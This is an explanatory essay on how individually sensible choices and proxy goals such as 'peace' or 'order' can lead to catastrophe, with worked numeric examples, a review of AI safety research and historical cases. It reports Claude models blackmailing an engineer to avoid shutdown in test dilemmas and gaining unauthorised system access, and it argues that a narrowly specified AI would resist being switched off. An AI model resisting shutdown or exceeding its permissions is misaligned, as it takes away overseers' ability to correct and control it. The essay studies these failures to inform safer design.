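# Rational-looking decisions that lead to collective catastrophe in AI safety

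## How can sensible decisions add up to a catastrophe?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of the risks it covers come from decisions that are sensible individually but disastrous together. A *locally sensible decision* is one that is reasonable given the decision-maker's goal, information and options. The *collective outcome* is the result for everyone affected once many such decisions, or one made at large scale, have taken effect. Economists and sociologists have long studied how locally sensible decisions can lead to bad collective outcomes. AI researchers began studying the subject seriously around 2018, when companies and governments were handing more and more decisions to software that acts faster than people can check it.

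Sensible decisions can add up to a catastrophe in three ways. In the first, a single system pursues a worthy goal, such as peace or public order, across a whole society, but the goal as written omits something people care about. Suppose a government rewards a system for lowering the number of reported assaults. The system could succeed by making assaults harder to report. The number of reports is a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose *perverse instantiation*. In the second, many parties each act in their own interest and together produce a result they all dislike. For example, fishing fleets empty a sea, or AI companies rush to build a technology they fear because their rivals are rushing. In the third, a single society takes many steps over a long time, each an improvement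 on the situation just before it, and ends up somewhere it would have refused to go in one step.

### A worked example

The case of many self-interested parties is the easiest to state exactly. Suppose n people use a common resource and each may take one unit. Each unit taken gives the taker a benefit b and does harm c, which is split equally among all n users, including the taker. Taking a unit therefore changes the taker's own position by b − c/n and the group's total by b − c.

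Suppose taking gives the taker a benefit of b = 1 and causes a harm of c = 4, split equally among n = 10 users. The taker's share of the harm is 0.4, so taking leaves them 0.6 better off. But if all ten take, the total harm is 40 and each user's share is 4, leaving each at −3 instead of the 0 they would have had if everyone had refrained.

| How many of the other nine take | Result of refraining | Result of taking |
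|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| 9 | −3.6 | −3.0 |

Taking is better than refraining by 0.6 in every row, whatever the others do. Two takers are still better off than if nobody had taken anything. Once there are three, every taker is worse off than that, even though taking is still the better choice for each of them.

This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. It arises when c is greater than b, so that everyone loses if all take, but less than n times b, so that each taker's benefit still exceeds their own share of the harm. This range widens as the group grows. With a thousand users, a person still gains by taking a unit that does 900 times as much harm as good.

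With n = 2 and c = 1.5, the example becomes the prisoner's dilemma. If both players refrain, each gets 0. If one takes, the taker gets 0.25 and the other gets −0.75. If both take, each gets −0.5. Each player does better by taking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither took.

The outcome in which everyone takes is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. A user who stops taking while the other nine carry on moves from −3 to −3.6. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (Schelling, 1978) gives the example of a hanged man, whose body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging.

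The users there act as they do because of an *externality*, a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Each unit a user takes does a harm of 4, of which that user bears 0.4 and the other nine together bear 3.6.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) asks how many people must hold back together to be better off, even if everyone else carries on. In the example here, the answer is three. If three users refrain and seven take, the three each get −2.8, slightly better than the −3 they would get if all ten took, while the seven benefit from their restraint and get −1.8. But any one of the three would gain 0.6 by quitting. A partial agreement can therefore help its members and still be fragile, which is a familiar problem with treaties.

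### Rational, or only rational-looking

The users in this example are rational in the economist's narrow sense: each picks the best available means to their own ends, and knowing more would not change the choice. Other decisions only look rational, because the goal or the decision-maker's model of the world leaves something out. A warning can help someone who has overlooked a danger, but it does little for these ten users, who already know every number in the table. They need an enforceable rule, a charge of more than 0.6 per unit, or some reason to trust one another.

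*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), which draws on Manheim's earlier work with Scott Garrabrant, describes four ways a decision-maker's model of the world can fall short when the decision-maker optimizes hard for some measure of success. The measure may track the real goal only roughly, so that the highest scores increasingly reflect noise. The model may omit factors that hardly matter in ordinary conditions but dominate in extreme ones. Hard optimization may move the whole system into a new regime, where earlier relationships no longer hold. Or the decision-maker may have misread what causes what, so that acting on the supposed cause breaks the connection. All four problems can stay hidden while optimization is weak, and the decision-maker may build up a good record before they appear.

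Manheim also describes a small model in which agents who all want the same thing still bring about disaster. Each agent controls one variable and cannot see the others'. Their shared goal improves as the sum of the variables rises, but turns negative once the sum passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and ten agents each set their variable to 1, so the goal is worth 10. One agent, whose score has always improved with more effort, moves to 1.1. The sum is now 10.1 and the goal is worth −10.1. Manheim gives the example of fishing in several regions, where each group watches its local stock while the population as a whole nears collapse. Selfishness makes such cases worse, but they can happen without it. A single actor can also cross an unseen threshold after a series of steps that each improved the result.

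### Hardin, Schelling and Ostrom

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the unanticipated consequences of purposeful action in the 1930s, but the image most people now use comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), the essay that made the phrase famous, describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding animals. Hardin supposed that this could go on harmlessly for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease kept people and cattle few. The ruin comes when society becomes stable, even though the herdsmen's motives have not changed.

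Schelling took the idea well beyond shared resources. The 1973 article begins with ice hockey players, who went without helmets even after one of them, Teddy Green, suffered a terrible head injury. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player told *Newsweek* that going without was foolish, that he did so because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Another vowed to start wearing one, but Schelling noted that television viewers could see he had not. In secret ballots, players almost always favour a rule requiring helmets, according to the Taipei Times (2005). A player can consistently vote for the rule and still go without a helmet, because the rule would apply to everyone, while his own choice determines only what he wears.

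Schelling's other famous case is a model of neighbourhoods, which VoxEU's *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive* describes. Pennies and dimes on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people, and those with too few neighbours of their own kind move. Even mild preferences for similar neighbours can lead to sharp separation that few of the movers wanted. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, praises the model but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America began. The same caution applies to most of the models in this field. They show that ordinary motives can produce a result nobody wants, but it takes historical evidence to establish that those motives did so in a particular place.

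Self-interest also serves the common good much of the time. A baker who wants money bakes bread that other people want, and pays for the flour, the oven and the labour. These prices make the baker bear nearly all of the cost, c, so the baker goes ahead only when the benefit, b, is larger. Self-interest leads to collective harm only when a large part of the cost falls on people who cannot charge for it, and no rule, agreement or habit of restraint prevents the decision.

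Hardin thought that users of a commons could not supply such restraint themselves, and that the only remedies were state control and private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades collecting evidence to the contrary. *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 paper by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, summed up thirty years of research and concluded that such tragedies are "real, but not inevitable". In one of its cases, a grassland that runs through Russia, China and Mongolia, both of Hardin's remedies did worse than traditional group property. Russia and China had put herders into state collectives, and China later divided the pasture among households. Mongolia had let its herders keep their group property and move between seasonal pastures. About three-quarters of the Russian part had degraded and more than a third of the Chinese part, compared with a tenth of the Mongolian part.

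The grassland comparison is suggestive at best, because the three countries differ in many ways besides property law. The evidence from irrigation in Nepal is firmer. Farmers there built canals from mud, stone and trees, and governments and donors replaced some of them with concrete and steel. Farmers grew more crops with their own systems. After controlling for system size, slope, differences in farmers' incomes and other water sources, researchers found that government ownership and modern headworks were each associated with less water reaching the far end of the canals. The planners of one new system had studied the engineering but ignored the farmers' rules for sharing water.

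Laboratory games that Ostrom ran with colleagues support the same conclusion. Eight people who could not talk to one another overused a common resource even more than the Nash equilibrium predicts. The herdsmen in Hardin's pasture don't talk to one another either. Groups that could talk, and that chose to set up their own system of fines, earned about 90 percent of the best possible return.

Ostrom and colleagues found that people are most likely to govern a shared resource themselves when they depend heavily on it, understand it in the same way, trust each other somewhat at the outset and are free to make their own rules. Size, complexity and divergent interests make agreement harder. They expected the hardest problems to be those that need international cooperation, and they noted that some global systems, such as the climate, recover from a wide range of human actions until those actions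 pass a threshold. They also valued having many local arrangements, because people can learn by trial and error in each one, and a failure in one place doesn't make the others fail. There is much less room for that kind of learning with a technology that could do worldwide damage in one failure, which is a reason to doubt that the successes Ostrom documented would carry over to the worst cases in AI.

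### How the idea entered AI safety

Early AI safety research mostly focused on making one system do what its designers want. In a 2018 paper, Manheim argued that interacting systems can fail in further ways, and named five. In *accidental steering*, the combined effects of several agents push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate, as in the threshold model. In *coordination failure*, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, for example by putting so much into competing for a resource that they have little left for using it. In the other three, an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model, feeds the victim false or selected evidence, or takes over the computer on which the victim runs. Manheim thought such failures were to some degree unavoidable, because any model is simpler than the world it describes, and that world includes the other agents. The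 paper offers toy models and scattered examples, so it gives little idea of how often the failures occur. Manheim called those seen by 2018 "minimally disruptive" and expected worse from more sophisticated agents.

Discussions of AI risk had usually distinguished accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, from misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed adding *structural risk*, which comes from incentives and interactions and doesn't require a faulty system or a malicious user. A risk is structural if the danger would have been much the same had any single person or machine behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

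Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways of 1914. The timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one reading this helped to turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that a technology can make a disaster more likely even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

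Competition can also affect how a machine is designed. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The categories overlap here, since the crash can be described as an accident, as negligence or as the effect of market pressure, and all three descriptions are partly true. The structural description, market pressure, is useful mainly because it suggests a remedy that the others don't, which is to change what the engineers stood to gain or lose.

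*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written by more than forty researchers, gives the fullest classification so far. It sorts the failures of *AI agents* by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate. AI agents are systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal, often with tools. The researchers name Manheim's paper as the closest forerunner of their own, though they think that not every risk fits its focus on over-optimisation.

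*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Although each model followed a good rule, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

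They use *conflict* broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Wars and lawsuits count, as does the outcome in the table above where all ten users get −3. A mild example is an AI assistant that makes a reservation at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, as when pricing programs keep prices high at the customers' expense. For the sellers, collusion solves a social dilemma, so a general wish for more cooperative AI needs some care.

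Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' goals, and greater skill may make both worse. Making each agent loyal to the person it serves is not enough either, because those people have diverging interests, and a perfectly loyal agent in the worked example takes the unit.

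## Why might an AI told to secure peace or order do great harm?

An AI agent that is loyal to one person may harm everyone else, but a system that works for a whole society could also cause a catastrophe, even with a goal as decent as peace. People state the goal through a proxy objective, such as the number of violent deaths, which leaves out other things they value. A more capable system can find and carry out more plans, and the plan with the best score may sacrifice whatever the proxy leaves out, because doing so doesn't lower the score.

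### From Wiener's warning to edge instantiation

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried most about speed. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. People might not understand such a machine's strategy until long after it had been carried out, so they might not know when to switch the machine off. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

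Wiener also thought that learning machines might one day control the launch of nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to teach them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine could win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener's advice was to be quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Researchers have since tested a version of his worry by giving language models command in simulated crises.

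Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "perverse instantiation" for this kind of failure. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the book, retells one of its examples, in which people ask an AI to make them smile and it manipulates their facial muscles directly. Modest goals can go wrong too. An AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips can always become a little more certain that there are ten by checking again or building better checking equipment, so stopping never scores higher than continuing to check.

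Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* (2016) explains why such surprises should be systematic. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had suggested training an AI to make people smile, using pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that the way to get the most smiling faces is to fill the universe with microscopic ones. The objective counts faces and ignores their size, so the best-scoring plan makes them as small as possible. Maximising selects extreme results, whereas ambiguity in the word "smile" alone would make some results odd and leave others normal. Yudkowsky credits the general rule to the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a system that maximises some features of the world tends to push the rest to extreme values, so a system that maximises human safety drives human freedom to zero.

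Yudkowsky's argument depends on two assumptions: human values are too complex for anyone to write down in full, and a powerful optimiser doesn't favour good outcomes unless someone has built it to.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a country of ten million people has 500 violent deaths a year, and its government tells an AI to make that number as small as possible. The AI scores each plan by the number of violent deaths per year once the plan has taken full effect. The citizens also care about being free and about people continuing to exist. Let the true value of a year be 5,000 × s × f − d, where s is the population as a share of today's, f is people's freedom on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of violent deaths. All these numbers are invented.

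| Plans the system can carry out | Best-scoring plan | Violent deaths a year | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | Leave things as they are | 500 | 4,500 |
| The same, plus mediation of disputes | Mediation | 400 | 4,600 |
| The same, plus total surveillance and confinement | Surveillance and confinement | 20 | 980 |
| The same, plus an end to all births | A world without people | 0 | 0 |

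The score improves in every row. The true value rises at first, because mediation saves a hundred lives without reducing anyone's freedom, then falls sharply, because confinement cuts freedom to 0.2. The last plan doesn't require killing anyone. If nobody has children, the last person dies peacefully about a century later, and there are no violent deaths after that.

Anyone testing the system while mediation was its most ambitious option would have found that it got better results as it became more capable. Yudkowsky calls the later expansion of its options a context change.

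Forbidding specific harmful plans may not prevent harm, because the system can switch to another harmful plan. If the government rules out ending births, the system moves to confinement. If the government also rules out confinement, the system might sedate everyone. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other machines to carry the water.

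Another possible fix is to set a good-enough target, such as 450 deaths or fewer a year, and give no credit for reductions beyond it. Mediation averages 400 deaths a year but has bad years, so suppose it meets the target 95 percent of the time. Confinement meets it 99.9 percent of the time, and a world without people always does. A system that maximises its chance of meeting the target still ranks a world without people first, confinement second and mediation last.

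The designer could instead tell the system to accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. All three plans now pass, so something else decides between them, such as which needs the fewest resources or which the system finds first. Yudkowsky notes that if even one stage of the search maximises something, such as saving disk space, that stage may favour an extreme plan. A system that accepts good-enough plans might also build a helper that maximises. The case against this system is still weaker than the case against a maximiser, because the 95 percent rule itself doesn't push it towards the extreme plan. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a reader cited the economist Herbert Simon's finding that people settle for good-enough answers, and argued that any sensibly designed mind would do the same.

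Including freedom in the score works better. Suppose the system maximises w × s × f − d, where w is a weight the designer chooses. Mediation then scores w − 400 and confinement scores 0.2w − 20, so mediation wins whenever w is above 475. The true weight is 5,000, so in this example the designer could be wrong by a factor of ten and still avoid the ruinous plan that results from leaving freedom out. But the designer now needs a measure of freedom, which is also a proxy. If it counts only freedom of movement, the best-scoring plan may be to let people go where they like and censor everything they say.

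### When an incomplete goal must end badly

We can't tell from hand-picked plans how general the pattern is. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when it must occur. In their model, people care about L features of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually a system can raise one feature only by lowering another. The designer can include only J of the features in the objective, where J is smaller than L. The system then keeps improving its score on that objective for as long as it can.

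They illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, to add some numbers, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement near 7.1 and the other two at zero.

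Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every feature left out of its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and spend the freed resources on a feature the objective includes.

The paper's main theorem is stronger. It shows that if an omitted feature can fall far enough, the system will end up below any given level of true value, however low. Among all possible worlds at or above that level, one has the best proxy score. The system can beat that score by pushing the omitted feature down and a named one up. The resulting world scores higher than any world at or above the level, so it must lie below it. This holds whichever features the designer names and however the system searches.

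The proof assumes that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level, so sacrificing one good for another eventually stops being worthwhile. This usually holds when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last or requires giving up more of something else. Without this assumption, the guarantee fails. Suppose safety and freedom always trade one for one, each unit is worth the same, and together they can't exceed 10. The system can then give up freedom for safety indefinitely while the total stays at 10.

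The loss is also limited if the features left out of the objective can't fall very far. A constitution that courts enforce might set such a limit. And if an omitted feature doesn't compete for resources with the ones in the objective, the system has no reason to change it to raise its score.

The theorem describes where a system ends up if it never stops optimising, but not how soon the decline begins. In the recommendation example, a designer who stopped the system at 20 would have been glad to have built it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the paper among those that discuss limiting a system's optimisation power to protect against badly specified goals.

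### Order as a goal in its own right

People mostly value order because it lets them get on with their lives. A designer can easily mistake this means for an end and reward order for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that in some settings even a slight mistake of this kind leads to very bad results. In one such setting, an agent can stay in a useful intermediate state or go on to the real goal, which gives a large reward, M, but is followed by a very long period with little reward. The designer's reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each moment in the intermediate state.

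Suppose M is 1,000 and the spell lasts 1,000 steps. Pursuing the real goal earns about 1 per step on average, while staying put earns 50, so the agent never moves on. Similarly, a system with a small reward for order might go on securing order indefinitely and never let people do anything with it.

A goal of preventing *all* serious harm also favours central control. Suppose each of ten million people has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a serious act of violence in a given year. That makes about ten such acts a year, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99 percent chance of a peaceful year, the system would need to cut each person's risk about a thousandfold. Most of the risk comes from people nobody suspects, so the system would have to be able to see and stop everyone, not just known suspects.

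Independent courts, rival agencies and neighbouring states add further risk and can undo the controls, as can the system's own operators. In the worked example, switching the system off would raise violent deaths from 20 a year back to 500, so its objective counts against letting anyone do so. The detection that makes the arrangement work would also make it hard to reverse, because people planning to dismantle it would be among the first detected. Human governments have also tried to impose order on whole societies, but they needed the cooperation of many officials and soldiers.

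*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes a serious argument for control on this scale. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, unless that civilisation has become very different from ours. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, but nobody knew in advance that they would be. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to make one.

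Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual, the world can't reliably stop every state, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment.

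Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what prevention might require. Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output, and it could also nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. Preventing some black balls would also require a world authority able to compel every state to take part. Bostrom suggests that a society could drift into total surveillance because each extension is convenient, or rush into it after losing a few cities.

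The case against such measures is also strong, and much of it comes from Bostrom. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave dissenters unable to hide from an intolerant majority. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took hold in it, the rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. Better social control within states may even have made wars between them worse, by helping governments tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Bostrom doesn't reach an overall judgment on such measures and regards the hypothesis itself as an open question.

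*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay critical of Bostrom's argument, says that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we may not have to assume technology will keep developing. The first point is much weaker if one person is enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is stronger, because societies can restrict particular inventions without watching everybody. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. A reader's comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* warns that critics often overstate Bostrom's position, which is that mass surveillance would be necessary if certain "black ball" technologies were invented, not that it is necessary now.

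A person who reads Bostrom's paper can weigh the lives that surveillance might save against the danger of tyranny. An AI whose only objective is to prevent certain harms would give weight to that danger only to the extent that tyranny caused more of those harms.

### Wouldn't a clever machine know what people meant?

Many people feel that no AI could be clever enough to take control of a country and still misunderstand a request for peace. Taking control would require an excellent grasp of politics, psychology and language, so, they reason, the AI would certainly know that nobody who asks for peace wants extinction. If it misread so plain a request, it would presumably misread much else and fail long before it became dangerous.

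The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore made an argument of this kind in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to an AI that is supposed to make people happy and does so by drugging them. Loosemore called such scenarios logically incoherent and thought the system would detect the fault in its own design. Loosemore's later version of the argument, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adds that the system would then probably modify itself to become more stable and safer.

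Language models have made this objection stronger. When asked how to reduce violent deaths, a current model will discuss policing, mediation and hospitals, because it has learned from human writing what people usually mean. Designers no longer have to list every exception. A reader of *Superintelligence 12* had already argued that anyone who can specify "make 10 paperclips" can also specify that the AI should do so without killing anyone or disturbing the world.

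The usual reply is that an AI can understand a wish without being motivated to fulfil it. In Bostrom's example, the AI knows what people meant when they asked it to make them smile, but its goal is smiles. A tax adviser may know what lawmakers intended and still use a loophole. Such an AI also would not change its goal after noticing the mismatch, because the change would be a loss by the standard of its current goal.

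The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, shares this reply's premise that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and concludes that intelligent machines needn't want to dominate anyone. But the argument about peace assumes only that the AI has a goal that control happens to serve, not that it wants to dominate.

Loosemore's objection works well against stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple request, but it doesn't rule out a machine that understands the request and does something else. How often training produces such a machine is an empirical question.

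### What recent training experiments found

Some of the best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of why its earlier Claude models had sometimes done harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one response, a model wrote that using what it knew about an engineer's affair "could be considered blackmail", but it went ahead because the main task it had been given was to serve American interests, and being shut down would end that work.

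The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI refuses to do wrong in similar dilemmas. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

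An even better method was to train the model on conversations unlike the test, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as some 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

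These results support part of Loosemore's optimism, because a model that learned reasons in one setting behaved better in a very different one. But the improvement didn't come from understanding alone. Kutasov and colleagues think the earlier models misbehaved largely because their safety training consisted mostly of chats and hardly covered work with tools. Training on dilemmas close to those in the test could also make a model look safer than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

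In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods carried over to a test the agents hadn't optimised for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten problems already had public tests, so the study is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has yet described.

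Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell why they behaved well. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" among the causes.

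In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Training can make models act on what they understand people to want, even in situations very different from the training examples. Nobody has shown that this would hold for a system with real power over a country, and the tests so far put models in much smaller roles.

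### Remedies in goal design

One response is to avoid giving an AI a goal like peace. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues for systems that follow instructions safely and are motivated above all to reject options for going rogue. Such a system can have somewhat mistaken values without causing a disaster, because it isn't trying to reshape the world to fit them. The approach works only if the system still refuses when a forbidden option would serve its assigned task very well, as in the blackmail tests.

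If a system does pursue a broad goal, its designers can make it uncertain about what that goal is. Suppose the system in the worked example assigns a 90 percent probability to the view that only violent deaths matter, and a 10 percent probability to the view that freedom matters too, with a weight of 5,000. Its expected weight on freedom is then 500, just above the 475 at which mediation beats confinement, so it would switch from confinement to mediation.

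Doubt also gives the system a reason to ask people what matters before acting. Compared with mediation, confinement is 380 points better if only deaths matter and 3,620 points worse if freedom matters too. If the system is 90 percent sure that only deaths matter, asking first has an expected gain of 342 points over mediation, because the system will confine people only if they say that only deaths matter. But if its doubt shrinks to 1 percent, confining people without asking has an expected gain of 340 points, and asking adds only about 36 more. Even a short delay might then lose more points than asking would add. And if the system never considers that freedom might matter, doubt about other things won't keep it from wrongly confining people.

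Another approach is to limit side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system leaves unchanged every feature its objective omits, and the objective values the other features correctly, any gain in its score is a real gain. They admit that keeping a system from affecting a large and unknown set of things is difficult. One proposal they discuss, by Armstrong and Levinstein, penalises a system for making the world different from how it would have been if the system had never existed. But ending a war changes a great many things, so a limit strict enough to rule out confinement might also rule out peace. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody knew a formula that captured what people mean by a large impact.

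The remaining remedy is to let people correct the system as it works. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person checks the world at regular intervals and can revise the objective or switch the system off. If the system can waste resources without limit, the person can guarantee no better result than switching it off at once, which gains nothing. But if the system gives up features left out of the objective only to improve those included, the person can do much better by always including the features that matter most at that moment. Each short step is then an improvement, as long as some features matter more than others. In the model, combining these revisions with a strict limit on side effects leads to the best possible outcome.

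People can correct a system only if it doesn't change the world faster than they can react, which was Wiener's concern in 1960. The system must also let them correct it, and one whose objective counts only violent deaths has a reason to resist. Designers therefore have to make a system accept correction even when its other goals favor resisting, and the blackmail tests were partly about whether models accept it in such cases.

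## What happened when governments imposed order on a large scale?

Long before AI, governments pursued simple goals across whole countries, so history offers a partial test of the argument that a worthy goal can backfire at scale. German states tried to get more timber from their forests, China tried to save grain from sparrows, and the United States tried to put out every wildfire. Each policy achieved its immediate aim for a while, but caused harm through something the officials' measure of success left out. The cases differ a good deal in how bad the harm was and how much warning the officials had.

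### Spruce in straight rows

*Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) begins with forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Rulers feared running out of wood and wanted a steady income from their forests. Their foresters made tables of how much timber a standard tree would hold at each age and used them to estimate the yield of a whole forest. Real forests were too mixed to fit the tables well, so the foresters cleared the old trees. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2017) describes how they planted Norway spruce, which yields timber fastest, in an evenly spaced grid.

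The first crop of spruce grew very well. Spruce took about eighty years to reach felling size, so the foresters who planted it had no second crop to judge by. When later generations planted spruce again on the same ground, it grew less well. The first trees had drawn on soil built up by the old mixed forest, and the new forest, cleared of undergrowth and dead wood, did not replenish it. Trees of one species and age were also more vulnerable to pests and storms. Scott quotes a German forester's estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce cut production by 20 to 30 percent. This figure is only a rough guide to the damage, because it is an expert's judgment about stands that did badly rather than a comparison with similar forests left alone.

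Villagers were harmed much sooner. They had used the old forest for grazing, firewood, food and medicines, none of which appeared in the timber tables. They could have warned the officials of these losses. The soil's decline was much harder to foresee, because testing for it would have taken more than a lifetime.

### The war on sparrows

In 1955 Mao Zedong heard from farmers that sparrows were eating their grain. He put sparrows, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes, on a list of four pests that China was to eliminate within seven years. The reasoning was partly correct, since adult sparrows do eat grain. But sparrows also eat insects, which make up as much as 70 to 80 percent of a fledgling's diet in spring and summer.

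Before the campaign, the biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao against killing sparrows. Zhu pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of them in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import sparrows. Mao went ahead, and from 1958 people smashed eggs, tore down nests and banged pots so that the birds could not land and dropped dead from exhaustion. When the Polish embassy in Beijing refused to let the hunters in, a crowd drummed outside for two days, and the staff cleared away the dead sparrows with shovels. People killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

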